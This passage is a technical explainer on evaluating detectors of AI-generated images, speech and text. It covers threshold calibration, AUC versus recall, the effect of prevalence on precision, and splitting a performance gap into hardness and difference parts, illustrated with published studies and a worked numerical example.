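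The NTIRE transformations include everyday changes, such as cropping, downscaling and repeated JPEG compression, as well as unusual ones, such as five random distortions in a row. The organisers also used their own detectors to identify the most difficult distortions and made the later stages of the challenge progressively harder. An AUC of 0.834 on these images shows that a detector has weaknesses, but it does not predict performance on a platform where most files have only been resized and compressed once.

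Jia and colleagues propose measuring durability along the route that files actually take. They define it as the probability that a signal recoverable before processing is still recoverable afterwards, with the processing drawn from what happens on that route. For a detector, a durability of 0.9 would mean that, of the fakes it catches in their original form, it still catches nine out of ten after they have been through the platform.

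An operator can weight the results for each generation setting by how often it is used, just as it can weight tools. Suppose the company's detector catches 60% of the new tool's fakes at the default settings, 50% in a fast mode with fewer steps, and 20% at an extreme guidance scale. The plain average is 43%. If 80% of users keep the defaults, 19% choose the fast mode and 1% use the extreme setting, recall in practice is 57.7%. The company should also report the three results separately, because usage can change quickly when an app changes its defaults.

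As with tools, the worst setting matters most when people are trying to avoid detection, but only if its output is still useful. Binoculars had its lowest AUC at a temperature of 1.3, where Llama mostly wrote nonsense. The detector did much better at settings whose vocabulary was closest to that of human texts, with an AUC of 0.919 when Llama could choose only among the 100 most likely tokens.

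## Is the threshold wrong, or can the classifier no longer tell the classes apart?

When recall drops at a fixed threshold, more of the fakes are scoring below it. If they still score above nearly all photographs, a lower threshold would catch most of them with few false positives. If they now score much like photographs, no threshold would help much. Recall alone doesn't show which has happened, but the false positive rate and the AUC usually do.

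### The running example with score curves

Suppose the detector's scores for photographs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company's threshold is then 1.645, because 5% of photographs score higher than that. Suppose also that fakes from familiar tools have scores with the same spread and a mean of 3.05. If Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a, then

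recall = Φ(mean of fakes − threshold) = Φ(3.05 − 1.645) = 92%

AUC = Φ((mean of fakes − mean of photographs) / √2) = Φ(3.05 / √2) = 0.984

Recall is the share of fakes that score above the threshold. AUC compares the fakes' scores with the photographs' scores, so two classifiers with 60% recall on the new fakes can have very different AUCs.

| Scores in the test | False positive rate | Recall | AUC | False positive rate needed for 92% recall |
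|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fakes, mean 3.05 | 5% | 92% | 0.984 | 5% |
| Only the fakes move, to a mean of 1.90 | 5% | 60% | 0.910 | 31% |
| Photographs and fakes both move down by 1.15 | 0.26% | 60% | 0.984 | 5% |
| 37% of the fakes score like photographs, the rest as before | 5% | 60% | 0.806 | 78% |

If both classes' scores have fallen by the same amount, here 1.15, the detector still separates them as well as before. A drop in the false positive rate, in this case from 5% to 0.26%, is the sign of such a shift. Lowering the threshold by 1.15, to about 0.49, restores the old result exactly.

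If only the fakes' scores have shifted, a threshold of 0.49 also catches 92% of the fakes, but it wrongly flags 31% of photographs. The detector still ranks most new fakes above most photographs, so the company can adjust the threshold to miss fewer fakes or wrongly flag fewer photographs. It would need a better detector to bring both error rates back to their old levels.

The last row could come from a tool with two modes, one of which leaves no trace the detector recognises. Moving the threshold would barely help, because the detector scores the fakes it misses the same way it scores photographs. A plot of the fakes' scores would show two humps.

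A new tool changes only the fakes. If the company tested the new fakes against its old photographs, only the fakes' scores can have moved. Assuming the scores of both classes follow normal curves of equal spread, the drop to 60% must then mean that the classifier separates the classes less well. The scores of both classes move together when something changes every file, such as a platform starting to recompress uploads, or when the subject matter of both classes changes.

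### High AUC, low recall

A threshold can be badly placed even if only the fakes' scores have changed. When familiar fakes score far above photographs, any threshold in the gap between them gives nearly perfect validation results. New fakes can then fall below the threshold while still scoring above almost every photograph. This probably happened to the CLIP detector of Thakur and colleagues, which had a recall of 56.8% and an AUC of 0.966.

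Gushchin and colleagues found the same pattern in detectors they trained on their own data set, REALIS. On images from a version of the generator FLUX.1-dev, the detector DMID had an AUC of about 0.92, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it caught only 35% of fakes and flagged fewer than 1% of real images. If its scores followed normal curves like those above, allowing 5% false positives would have raised recall to about 63%. Another detector, LASTED, had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of fakes, because it scored nearly all images of both classes below the threshold. Normal curves of equal spread would put its false positive rate at about 0.8%, but the real figure was below 0.05%, so estimates based on these curves are rough.

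Detectors can rank very differently depending on the kind of measure a tester uses. On the hardest part of REALIS, the correlation between the detectors' ranking by AUC and their ranking by F1 at the default threshold was only 0.35. DMID came first by AUC and fifth by F1. The detector Effort came second by F1 although it flagged 59% of real images, because F1 does not count real images correctly left unflagged.

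The averages on REALIS show that scores shifted for fakes but not for real images. Between the standard test and the hardest part, mean recall fell from 69.3% to 44.7% and mean AUC from 0.859 to about 0.75, while the false positive rate averaged 16% on both. A lower threshold could have recovered some recall, but much of the loss occurred because the classifiers were worse at telling the hardest fakes from real images.

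In the same data set, the detectors gave higher scores to more visually appealing images, both real and fake, without separating the two classes any better. The team sorted the images into fifths by a score for visual appeal. From the least to the most appealing fifth, the false positive rate rose from 8.8% to 16.0% and the share of missed fakes fell from 58.4% to 45.0%. With every generator weighted equally, AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.77.

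Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, suggest why so often only the fakes' scores shift. A detector trained on GAN images classified 99.6% of real images correctly but caught only 3% of fakes from Latent Diffusion. In their account, the detector had learned to recognise the traces of GANs and treated everything else as real, including images from unfamiliar generators. Even with the best threshold for the test images, chosen using the test labels, the old detector did worse than their new one, so the threshold was not its only problem.

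### Adding a constant to every score

*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, by Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, proposes a simple fix for detectors that misclassify too many fake images as real. The fix adds the same number to every score, which is equivalent to moving the threshold.

The argument starts from what a score means. A detector trained in the usual way produces a number f(x) that estimates the log-odds that image x is fake, given the mix of images in its training data:

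f(x) = log [ P_train(x|fake) · P_train(fake) ] − log [ P_train(x|real) · P_train(real) ]

An image is more likely fake than real when this number is above zero. On new data, the rule that makes the fewest errors uses the same formula with the new probabilities. The new log-odds can be written as the old score plus corrections:

new log-odds = f(x) + log [ P_new(x|fake) / P_train(x|fake) ] − log [ P_new(x|real) / P_train(x|real) ] + δ

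Here δ is the change in the log-odds that a random image is fake, so it depends only on prevalence and is the same for every image. Yang and colleagues assume that real images have not changed, which makes the correction for real images zero. They also assume that the correction for fakes is roughly the same number, c, for every new fake, reasoning that images from one generator tend to differ from the training fakes in a consistent way. The new log-odds are then f(x) + c + δ, and the best threshold moves from 0 to −(c + δ).

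Taken literally, the assumption of a constant c is very restrictive. If every kind of new fake were more common than in training by the same factor, the new fakes would be a selection of the old kinds, which we wouldn't expect from a new generator. The assumption also fails in the running example. When the mean score of the fakes drops from 3.05 to 1.90, the correction for fakes, calculated from the score curves, falls by 1.15 for each one-point increase in score. Lowering the threshold still raises balanced accuracy from 77.5% to 82.9%. Lowering the threshold can therefore work when the assumption is false, so its success is not evidence that the assumption holds.

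The team uses 100 images from the test data to find the new threshold. With labels, they smooth the scores of the real and fake images into two curves and choose the threshold that minimises the sum of the two error rates. Without labels, they look for the point around which all the scores balance, which their appendix shows is the mean score.

The table gives the accuracy of detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested on four of GenImage's generators. Each test contains equal numbers of real and fake images.

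| Detector and generator | Original threshold | New threshold, with labels | New threshold, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE on Midjourney | 69.4% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| RINE on GLIDE | 53.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Fusing on VQDM | 64.8% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| CNNSpot on Midjourney | 55.1% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| CNNSpot on BigGAN | 50.0% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

RINE's accuracy on Midjourney images was 69.4%, which means it caught only about 39% of the fakes if it flagged no real images. Changing only the threshold raised accuracy to 96.3%, so the scores of the two classes hardly overlapped. RINE had therefore learned cues that carried over to Midjourney, but some of them may concern compression, because GenImage's fakes and photographs differ in file format.

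CNNSpot's scores on Midjourney were also informative, but much less so, since nearly a quarter of the images remained on the wrong side of the new threshold. On BigGAN, no threshold, even one chosen using labels, raised accuracy much above 50%, which a detector can reach by giving every image the same answer.

The drop to 38.1% without labels means that the fakes tended to score lower than the real images, since a threshold in the middle of the scores would give about 50% if both classes had the same distribution of scores. If the scores in each class followed normal curves of equal spread, 38.1% would correspond to an AUC of about 0.33. The detector retained some ability to tell the classes apart, but a method that always treats higher scores as fake cannot use it because the order is reversed.

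The same detector can fail on one test because its threshold is wrong and on another because its scores for the two classes overlap. On Chameleon, a collection of generated images from the web, choosing the threshold with labelled images raised RINE's accuracy only from 58.5% to 58.8%. The other eight detectors reached at most 67.4%. Yang and colleagues plotted the scores and found that those for real and fake images overlapped heavily for all nine detectors.

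### How much new data does a threshold need?

Adjusting the threshold with just two images can improve accuracy slightly. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the original version of their classifier CNNSpot, trained on ProGAN, on ten other image sources. Average accuracy was 78.0% with the threshold learned in training, 80.5% with a threshold adjusted using one real and one fake image from each source, and 87.5% with the best possible threshold for each source. The two-image adjustment improved results on seven sources and made them worse on three, including StarGAN, where accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. The best possible threshold raised accuracy on face-swap images from 53.5% to 80.7%, so most of the apparent failure on those images came from the threshold.

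A hundred images are enough to find a rough midpoint between two classes, but not to set a precise false positive rate. If 50 of them are photographs, a threshold set so that 5% of photographs exceed it depends on the two or three highest-scoring ones. The actual false positive rate would vary from one sample to the next by about three percentage points either way.

A threshold set without labels also depends on how common fakes are in the sample. In the running example, suppose the new fakes have a mean score of 1.90 and make up half of the sample. The overall mean is then 0.95, halfway between the two class means. If fakes make up only 1% of the sample, the overall mean is 0.019, and a threshold there would flag 49% of photographs. Fakes made up at least about 40% of the images in every test set that Yang and colleagues used, so their results do not show how the method would perform on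 a platform where fakes are rare.

### Keeping the threshold fixed

RINE's 96.3% required a threshold fitted to Midjourney images, and its results on other generators required other thresholds. An operator who receives a picture usually does not know which generator to suspect. *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* (2021) made the same objection to CNNSpot, finding that it needed a different threshold for each GAN and noting that nobody knows the right one in advance.

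Khan and Jion (2025), in *Fixed-Threshold Evaluation of a Hybrid CNN-ViT for AI-Generated Image Detection*, argue that testers should not choose a new threshold for each condition, because doing so makes detectors look more robust than they are and hides failures that users would meet. In their protocol, testers choose thresholds on unaltered images for three targets: a false positive rate of about 1%, the best balance of recall and false positives, and the best F1. They then keep the thresholds fixed while they compress, blur or shrink the images.

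With the balanced threshold, a convolutional network with added frequency features was 93.3% accurate on unaltered images and 61.5% accurate after JPEG compression at quality 60. A vision transformer fell only from 92.9% to 88.4%. If a company had set its threshold once and then received compressed images, its users would have experienced this loss of accuracy. Halving the images' size cut the convolutional network's accuracy to 56.4% and the transformer's to 80.5%.

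Khan and Jion conclude that compression destroyed the fine traces the convolutional network relied on. They may be right, but accuracy at a fixed threshold cannot establish this, and they report no AUC for compressed images. The network's AUC on unaltered images was 0.982. If each class's scores are normally distributed, an accuracy of 61.5% could mean that both classes' scores had shifted by 2.2 standard deviations in the same direction, leaving the AUC at 0.982. It could equally mean that the threshold was still in the best place and the AUC had fallen to 0.66. A new threshold would fully restore accuracy in the first case but would not help in the second.

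The size of the drop is also uncertain. The study used the same 7,000 images to choose thresholds and to report results. Its accuracies come from the best single training run, which had an AUC of 0.982, while the average AUC over three runs on the same collection was 0.759. The experiment is better evidence that the protocol is useful than of how much compression harms this kind of network.

A test at the old threshold measures how well the classifier would work for users if the operator changed nothing. AUC, or accuracy at the best threshold for the new data, measures how well the scores still separate the classes. RINE would have missed most Midjourney images at its old threshold, even though its scores still separated them almost completely from real images. An operator deciding whether to switch off a detector needs the result at the old threshold, while a developer deciding whether to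 retrain it needs both.

Some studies report both results at a chosen threshold and AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. *ArtifactBench* (2026), a test of detectors of AI-generated music, uses separate calibration tracks to choose the threshold that maximises recall with at most 5% false positives. It then fixes that threshold and reports AUC separately, so that a lucky choice of threshold isn't mistaken for a better detector. *Fusion Under Component Failure* gives the best possible threshold for its test images but labels the result as too optimistic. On 2,000 images from a collection of faces, that threshold raised AIDE's accuracy from 74.6% to 79.1%. The AUC was 0.882, so most of the remaining errors came from overlap between the two classes' scores.

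### Thresholds an operator can change

An operator can set a different threshold for each condition if it can tell which condition applies. A platform knows a file's format, and often its approximate compression quality. If compression lowers every score by 1.15, the platform can use a threshold of 1.645 for uncompressed images and 0.49 for compressed ones. Using 0.49 for both would wrongly flag 31% of the uncompressed photographs. If half of the uploads are compressed and the platform has to use a single threshold, setting it at 1.32 would keep false positives at 5% overall and catch 96% of uncompressed fakes and 72% of compressed ones.

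Resetting the threshold for a known condition requires only genuine items, as in Pandey's tests. The platform can compress a batch of genuine photographs and set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. In the example where both classes' scores fall together, this brings recall back to 92%. If only the fakes' scores have fallen, the threshold stays at 1.645 and recall stays at 60%, because the photographs' scores haven't changed.

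In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, a study of detecting AI-generated text, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two collections with one threshold, chosen on validation data and then kept fixed, because an operator seldom has labelled examples from each new source. Average balanced accuracy was 93.1%. On the RAID benchmark, they followed the official rules and set a separate threshold for each domain so that exactly 5% of human texts were flagged. Recall was 99.0%. The two figures measure different things on different texts, so the higher one does not mean that the detector would work better on RAID's domains in practice. Using separate thresholds for news and poetry is realistic if the operator knows which type each text is and has human-written examples of both.

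The ASVspoof 5 organisers make the same distinction with the two weighted errors they compute for speech detectors. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) uses "discrimination loss" for the error that remains at the ideal threshold and "calibration loss" for the extra error from a misplaced threshold. As *QBFF* (2026) notes, a detector can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated.

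Calibrating a detector on familiar attacks may not be enough for new ones. *WeDefense* (2026) rescaled the scores of two speech detectors using the ASVspoof 5 development set, then measured the weighted error at the fixed threshold.

| Weighted error at the fixed threshold | Development set, before | Development set, after | Final test, before | Final test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.741 | 0.283 | 0.887 | 0.723 |
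| SSL-MHFA | 0.121 | 0.047 | 0.417 | 0.224 |

On the development set, rescaling removed about 62% of each detector's error. On the final test, which uses other methods of faking speech, it removed 46% of SSL-MHFA's error but only 18% of ResNet18's. The remaining error could come from scores that had shifted again or from classes that now overlapped. The error at the best threshold for the final test would show which.

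### Precision when fakes are rare

A change in prevalence can change how often a detector's flags are correct, even when its score and decision for any given image stay the same. In the running example, precision on familiar tools falls from about 95% when half the images are fake to about 16% when 1% are. Out of 10,000 images, the detector catches 4,600 fakes and wrongly flags 250 photographs at the higher prevalence, but catches 92 fakes and wrongly flags 495 photographs at the lower one.

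On a balanced test, precision can also stay high when recall falls sharply. At the new tool's 60% recall, precision is still 92%, because half the test items are fakes and the number caught still far exceeds the number of false alarms. If only 1% of the items were fakes, precision would be 11%.

An operator may want to raise the threshold when fakes are rare. In Yang and colleagues' formula, a fall in the share of fakes from 50% to 1% makes δ about −4.6. For the familiar fakes in the running example, the threshold that minimises total errors rises from 1.525 to 3.03. Precision would then be about 81%, but recall would fall to 51%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed fakes. The calculation also requires the new prevalence, which operators often have to estimate.

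If recall and the false positive rate don't change with prevalence, they are enough to calculate precision at any prevalence. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting precision against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic scale. Its example is a hypothetical classifier with 60% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Precision is 99.8% when half the items are targets, 86% at a prevalence of 1%, and 38% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

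Such a curve is only as reliable as the false positive rate used to calculate it. If a tester finds one false positive among 1,000 genuine photographs, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. At 1% prevalence, precision could be anywhere from 52% to nearly 100%. Testers who want to predict precision on a platform where fakes are rare therefore need many more genuine items than a balanced test normally contains.

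### PR-AUC on different test sets

PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall, so prevalence affects it too. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with two groups that have the same ROC curve, and so the same area under it (AUC). Average precision, the usual estimate of PR-AUC, was 0.918 in the group with 50% targets and 0.463 in the group with 5%.

The marketplace study contains a similar pair of results. The final detector had a mean PR-AUC of 0.892 on the native test, where 9.2% of images were fake. It scored 0.977 on a balanced sample of files from that test, in which each file was assigned one of eight encoding histories regardless of class. Kuturin and colleagues warn in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* that results from the balanced sample are not on the same scale as the others, so the higher figure should not be read as an improvement.

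Comparing PR-AUC across test sets with different prevalences can reverse a conclusion. In the running example, the detector separates photographs from familiar fakes much better than from new fakes, with an AUC of 0.984 against 0.910. If the company tested it on familiar fakes in a realistic sample with 1% fakes, and on new fakes in a balanced set, PR-AUC would be about 0.70 for the familiar fakes and 0.91 for the new ones, so the detector would appear to work better on the new fakes.

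This mistake is easy to make because many detection studies report average precision but say little about the proportions of real and fake images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the metric as insensitive to those proportions. This error had little effect on their own comparisons, because they collected equal numbers of each, but their figures are not comparable with average precision from an unbalanced test.

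Dividing PR-AUC by the chance level does not solve the problem. On the familiar fakes, the same detector scores 0.985 on a balanced set, about twice chance, and 0.70 with 1% fakes, which is 70 times chance. It is better to recalculate precision at one standard prevalence for every test set, which *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes as normalised precision. Testers can do this from the recall and false positive rate at each threshold, or by weighting real and fake items differently. A balanced standard is convenient for comparing detectors, but an operator who wants to know how many flagged items will be false alarms should use the prevalence on its own platform.

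## Are the new inputs harder, or only different?

If the new fakes score much like photographs, moving the threshold won't help much. Retraining might, unless the files contain too little evidence of their origin for any detector to use. The company in the running example can find out by training a second detector of the same design on some fakes from the new tool and testing it on others. If this reference model also misses many of them, the new fakes are hard for a detector of that design. If it catches nearly all of them, the original detector probably lacked the right training data.

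### Splitting the gap in two

Let E(A on B) be the error rate of a model trained on data A and tested on data B. The performance gap is

gap = E(old on new) − E(old on old)

Adding and subtracting the reference model's error, E(new on new), splits the gap into two parts:

gap = [E(new on new) − E(old on old)] + [E(old on new) − E(new on new)]

The first bracket, the hardness gap, compares the errors of two models, each tested on the kind of data it was trained on. The second bracket, the difference gap, compares the errors of two models on the new data, one trained on the old data and one on the new. It is therefore the part of the total gap that training on the new data removes.

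The company's detector misses 8% of familiar fakes and 40% of fakes from the new tool, a gap of 32 points. Suppose that, with its threshold also set for 5% false positives, the reference model misses 12% of the new fakes. The hardness gap is then 4 points and the difference gap is 28, so retraining would recover most of the loss. If it misses 35% instead, the hardness gap is 27 points and the difference gap is 5, so retraining would recover little.

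The error measure affects what each part includes. If the company uses miss rates at thresholds set in advance, a misplaced threshold adds to the difference gap, because the reference model has its own threshold. The equal error rate (EER) excludes this effect. A new labelling rule also adds to the difference gap, because the reference model is trained on the new labels.

### The test in image recognition

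The method comes from research on image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3–15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. They suspected the new images were slightly harder, but their new CIFAR-10 set had only 2,000 images, too few to train a comparable model and check.

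In *CIFAR 10.2* (2020), Lu, Nott and colleagues released another reproduction of CIFAR-10, this time with 10,000 training images as well as 2,000 test images, so researchers could train reference models on it. *Harder or Different?* (Müller, Evans and colleagues, 2024), which later applied the method to synthetic speech, reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 lost an average of about 15 points of accuracy on the new images, 10 because the images were harder and 5 because they were different.

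*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, explains why the comparison should keep the test data fixed. One of its tasks is to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, with training photographs from Europe and test photographs from North America. Densely packed heads are harder to detect, and some regions grow wheat more densely than others. If the North American fields were denser, a model trained on European photographs would do worse on them than on European fields, but a model trained on North American photographs might also do poorly on them. The fall in accuracy between continents would then overstate the effect of the shift.

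Ideally, the reference model would train on as much new data as the original model had old data. Since new data are usually scarce, *WILDS* often replaced part of the old training set with new examples and kept its size about the same. On the wheat photographs, average accuracy was 49.6% for models trained without the new regions and 63.3% for models trained on the mixture, a gap of 13.7 points. The true gap may be larger, because a model trained on a mixture has to fit both kinds of data.

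Some data sets in the benchmark lack this control for difficulty. On medical images, accuracy fell from 93.2% at hospitals seen in training to 70.3% at a new one, and some of that 22.9-point drop could be because the new hospital's images are harder to classify. The data sets were also chosen for their large drops, so the benchmark can't show how common such drops are.

One data set left out of *WILDS* is a clear case of harder inputs. It records stops by New York police under the "stop-and-frisk" policy, and the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce these disparities, so a lack of suitable training data could not explain them. *WILDS* suggests that biased policing may have made the records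 for those groups noisier.

### Speech detectors

Müller and colleagues tested four detectors of synthetic speech. LCNN and RawNet2 are relatively small networks, while SSL-W2V2 and WhisperDF build on large models already trained on other speech. The old data were the ASVspoof 2019 recordings. The team pooled each collection, used 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained every detector five times. They also cut the silence at the start and end of each clip, because detectors could get near-perfect results on ASVspoof 2019 by using the length of the opening silence as a shortcut.

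They compared the old data with four kinds of new data:

- the same ASVspoof 2019 clips, cut from 8 seconds to a random 0.25 seconds
- ASVspoof 2021 LA, with the same synthesis methods as the 2019 set, but sent through real telephone and internet-call systems
- ASVspoof 2021 DF, with a wider variety of synthesis methods and some compressed files
- In-the-Wild, with genuine and fake recordings of 58 politicians and other public figures, collected from social networks and video sites

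Each cell in the table gives the hardness gap plus the difference gap, in percentage points of EER.

| Detector | Clips cut to 0.25 s | ASVspoof 2021 LA | ASVspoof 2021 DF | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 13.4 + 4.2 | 7.2 + 13.4 | 1.7 + 25.0 | −1.5 + 79.7 |
| RawNet2 | 30.4 + 3.0 | −0.6 + 15.9 | −2.2 + 20.3 | −6.4 + 47.0 |
| SSL-W2V2 | 11.8 + 11.2 | 0.6 + 11.2 | 0.1 + 14.0 | 0.1 + 30.2 |
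| WhisperDF | 8.4 + 16.6 | 0.8 + 9.9 | 0.1 + 15.1 | −0.5 + 31.9 |

Cutting the clips removes most of the information in them, so we would expect a large hardness gap. RawNet2's error rose by 33.4 points, and training on short clips would have removed only 3.0 of them. For WhisperDF, however, the difference gap was about twice the hardness gap. WhisperDF and SSL-W2V2 need a minimum length of audio, so the team joined short pieces until the input was long enough. This joined audio may have been unlike anything in the original training data, which could explain why these two detectors had much larger difference gaps than the others.

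On the telephone recordings, the hardness gap was within a point of zero for three of the four detectors, although Müller and colleagues had expected phone transmission to make fakes harder to detect. The transmitted audio still contained enough evidence of synthesis for a detector trained on phone audio to find. The estimate for RawNet2 is imprecise, though, with a standard deviation of 7 points across the five runs.

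On In-the-Wild, the total gaps ranged from 30 to 78 points, and training on the new collection removed all of them. Müller and colleagues conclude that larger models alone may not solve the problem, because more capacity might help with harder fakes but not with unfamiliar ones. The choice of model still seems to matter, since the difference gaps were about 30 points for the two detectors built on pretrained models and 47 and 80 for the others. The team sees such pretraining as promising.

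### Error rates above 50%

LCNN's gap of 78 points on In-the-Wild needs a different interpretation from the rest. The original detector's error on the new data is the difference gap plus the reference model's error. Because the reference model's error can't be negative, LCNN's average EER must have been at least 79.7%, while random guessing gives 50%. The detector mostly rated genuine recordings as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes.

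Reversing LCNN's scores would have reduced its EER to about 20% or less, lower than that of the other three detectors. RawNet2's difference gap was much smaller, but its error was at least 47%, so its scores may have contained almost no usable information. A gap of 80 points therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more information was lost than with a gap of 47. However, an operator would have needed labelled recordings to discover that LCNN's scores were reversed, and its gap varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

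A classifier can rank inputs in reverse order when a cue it learned to associate with one class appears mostly in the other. For example, a detector that had learned to associate background noise with fakes would get the order wrong on a collection of noisy speeches and clean synthetic voices. *Enhancing Generalization in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2024) reports another apparent reversal on the same collection, with an EER of 57% for a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019.

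Müller and colleagues also write that if the difference gap is large, the hardness gap must be small. This does not follow from the equation, because new data can be both harder and different. Their table has two counterexamples. SSL-W2V2 on short clips has a hardness gap of 11.8 points and a difference gap of 11.2, and LCNN on telephone recordings has gaps of 7.2 and 13.4.

When the new data are very hard, a small difference gap is weak evidence that the original detector's cues are sound. If the reference model has an EER of 40% on those data, a detector that guesses at random, with an EER of 50%, is only 10 points worse. The gap would therefore be small even if nothing the detector had learned carried over.

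### Newer speech and faces

*SpeechFake* (2025) comes close to repeating the test on newer speech. It trained a separate detector on the output of each of eight recent speech generators and tested every detector on all eight. Error was low on the generator used in training and generally much higher on the others, although some pairs worked well, such as training on FireRedTTS and testing on ChatTTS. If every generator is easy for a detector trained on it, the generators must be similarly hard. Most of the extra error on other generators therefore arose because their output was different rather than harder, as in the experiments of Müller and colleagues.

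A high error on unseen inputs is easy to misread without a reference model trained on similar inputs. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) tested recordings that combine speech with other sounds, either of which may be fake. On SoulX-Podcast, a source of synthetic speech absent from training, the equal error rate was 37–50% when only the speech was fake and 16–20% when the other sound was fake as well. For two sources that had appeared in training, faking the other sound hardly changed the result. The paper infers that the SoulX-Podcast speech is probably inherently harder to detect, and that the fake background gave the detectors an easier cue. But the same pattern could arise only because the detectors had not been trained on that source. Testing a detector trained on SoulX-Podcast speech would show whether the speech is inherently harder to detect.

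Testing a detector trained on other data can sometimes show whether new inputs are harder or only different. *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) studies fake videos of faces. Older fakes usually paste a generated face into a real frame and leave traces where the two blend, whereas newer tools generate the whole frame. GenD-PE, the best earlier detector in the paper's comparison, had a mean AUC of 95.0% on ten data sets of pasted faces and 78.1% on five data sets of fully generated frames.

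The team's own detector, TwinD, starts from the same pretrained network as GenD-PE. To its training data they added real frames that had been passed through an autoencoder or blended with altered copies of themselves. TwinD reached a mean AUC of 95.6% on the five newer data sets without training on them. The newer fakes therefore contained plenty of usable evidence, and their difficulty cannot explain most of GenD-PE's 17-point drop. If TwinD had also failed, the cause would have been unclear, because its training might have been unsuitable too.

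### Hidden messages and camera sources

Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in ordinary files, have long dealt with the same problem. A sender hides a message in a photograph, called the cover, by making tiny changes to it. A detector trained on covers from one camera may fail on covers from another, because a change of camera affects a photograph far more than a hidden message does. Researchers call this cover-source mismatch.

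Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024), in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, point out that researchers have used "cover-source mismatch" to mean both the difference between two sources and the damage it does to a detector. They use it only for the difference, because the damage also depends on the detector. Two detectors can do equally well on the source they trained on, yet only one of them may fail on a different source. They define a source's intrinsic difficulty as the error rate of a detector trained and tested on that source, or E(new on new) in the equation above. *Steganalysis into the Wild*, which introduced the idea, found that the software processing of raw images does more to define a source than the camera's sensor does.

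In *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, Giboulot, Bas and colleagues measured both terms for five cameras. For each camera, they took 10,000 photographs and 10,000 copies with hidden messages, used 70% for training, and averaged the false alarm and miss rates at the best threshold. They call the difference gap "source inconsistency". The results for two of the cameras are below, in percentages and percentage points.

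| Trained on → tested on | Error on old camera | Error on new camera | Reference model's error | Gap | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon D610 → Canon 500D | 1.6 | 44.3 | 16.8 | 42.7 | 15.2 | 27.5 |
| Canon 500D → Nikon D610 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 1.6 | −2.2 | −15.2 | 13.0 |

The detector trained on Canon images did slightly better on Nikon images than on Canon images, so an ordinary test would have shown no problem. Yet it made about nine times as many errors on the Nikon images as a detector trained on Nikon images. The failure was hidden because the Nikon images are much easier to classify. A company that tests its detector on a new tool and finds no drop in recall could be missing a similar failure if the new tool's fakes are unusually easy to detect.

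Changes in processing could increase error even more than a new camera. Giboulot and colleagues took raw images of the same scenes from one Canon camera and used different algorithms to fill in the missing colours. A detector trained on images from a simple algorithm had an error of 0.1% on such images, but 49.5% on images from another algorithm called PPG, which is almost the same as guessing. A detector trained on PPG images had an error of only 1.5% on them. Of the 49.4-point gap, 48.0 points therefore arose because the PPG images were different, and 1.4 because they were harder.

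Training on a mixture of cameras removed much of the loss in accuracy. A detector trained on an equal number of images from each of the five cameras, with no more training images in total, had an error of 20.4% on the Canon images, compared with 44.3% for the detector trained on Nikon images and 16.8% for the reference model. Its error on the Nikon images was 2.5%.

### Weak points of the reference model

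A reference model can have a low error because it relies on a shortcut. Suppose the company's new fakes are PNGs and its photographs are JPEGs. By relying on file format, the reference model misses only 12% of the fakes, when it would otherwise miss 35%. The company then assigns 23 points to the difference gap that belong in the hardness gap, and wrongly concludes that the new fakes are easy to detect with the right training.

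A shortcut in the old data also makes E(old on old) too low, which increases both the total gap and the hardness gap. The new data then seem hard only because the old test was too easy.

The main reason for caution about the In-the-Wild result is that Müller and colleagues do not mention keeping speakers or source recordings apart when they divided the collection into training and test sets. If pieces of one video ended up in both, the reference models could have recognised the speaker, the microphone or the video's compression without learning much about synthesis. The detectors' difference gaps would still show that the new collection was unfamiliar to them in some way, but the near-zero hardness gaps might be too low.

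The steganalysis experiments are less open to this objection. Each image with a hidden message is a copy of a photograph in the other class, so a classifier can't use subject, camera or processing to infer the label. Test builders who can't pair items this way can hold out whole speakers or recordings when they test the reference model. They can also test it on fakes that someone else collected from the same tool. If its error rises sharply on the second collection, its low error on the first was probably due to something other than the tool.

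Unequal amounts of training data can also make new inputs look harder than they are. The company may have 50,000 familiar fakes but only 1,000 from the new tool. If the detector trained on the 50,000 misses 8% of familiar fakes and a reference model trained on the 1,000 misses 30% of new ones, the hardness gap appears to be 22 points. But a detector trained on only 1,000 familiar fakes might miss 25% of familiar ones, which would make the gap 5 points. The company can also train the reference model on 250, 500 and 1,000 new fakes. If the error is still falling quickly at 1,000, the apparent hardness is partly due to a shortage of data.

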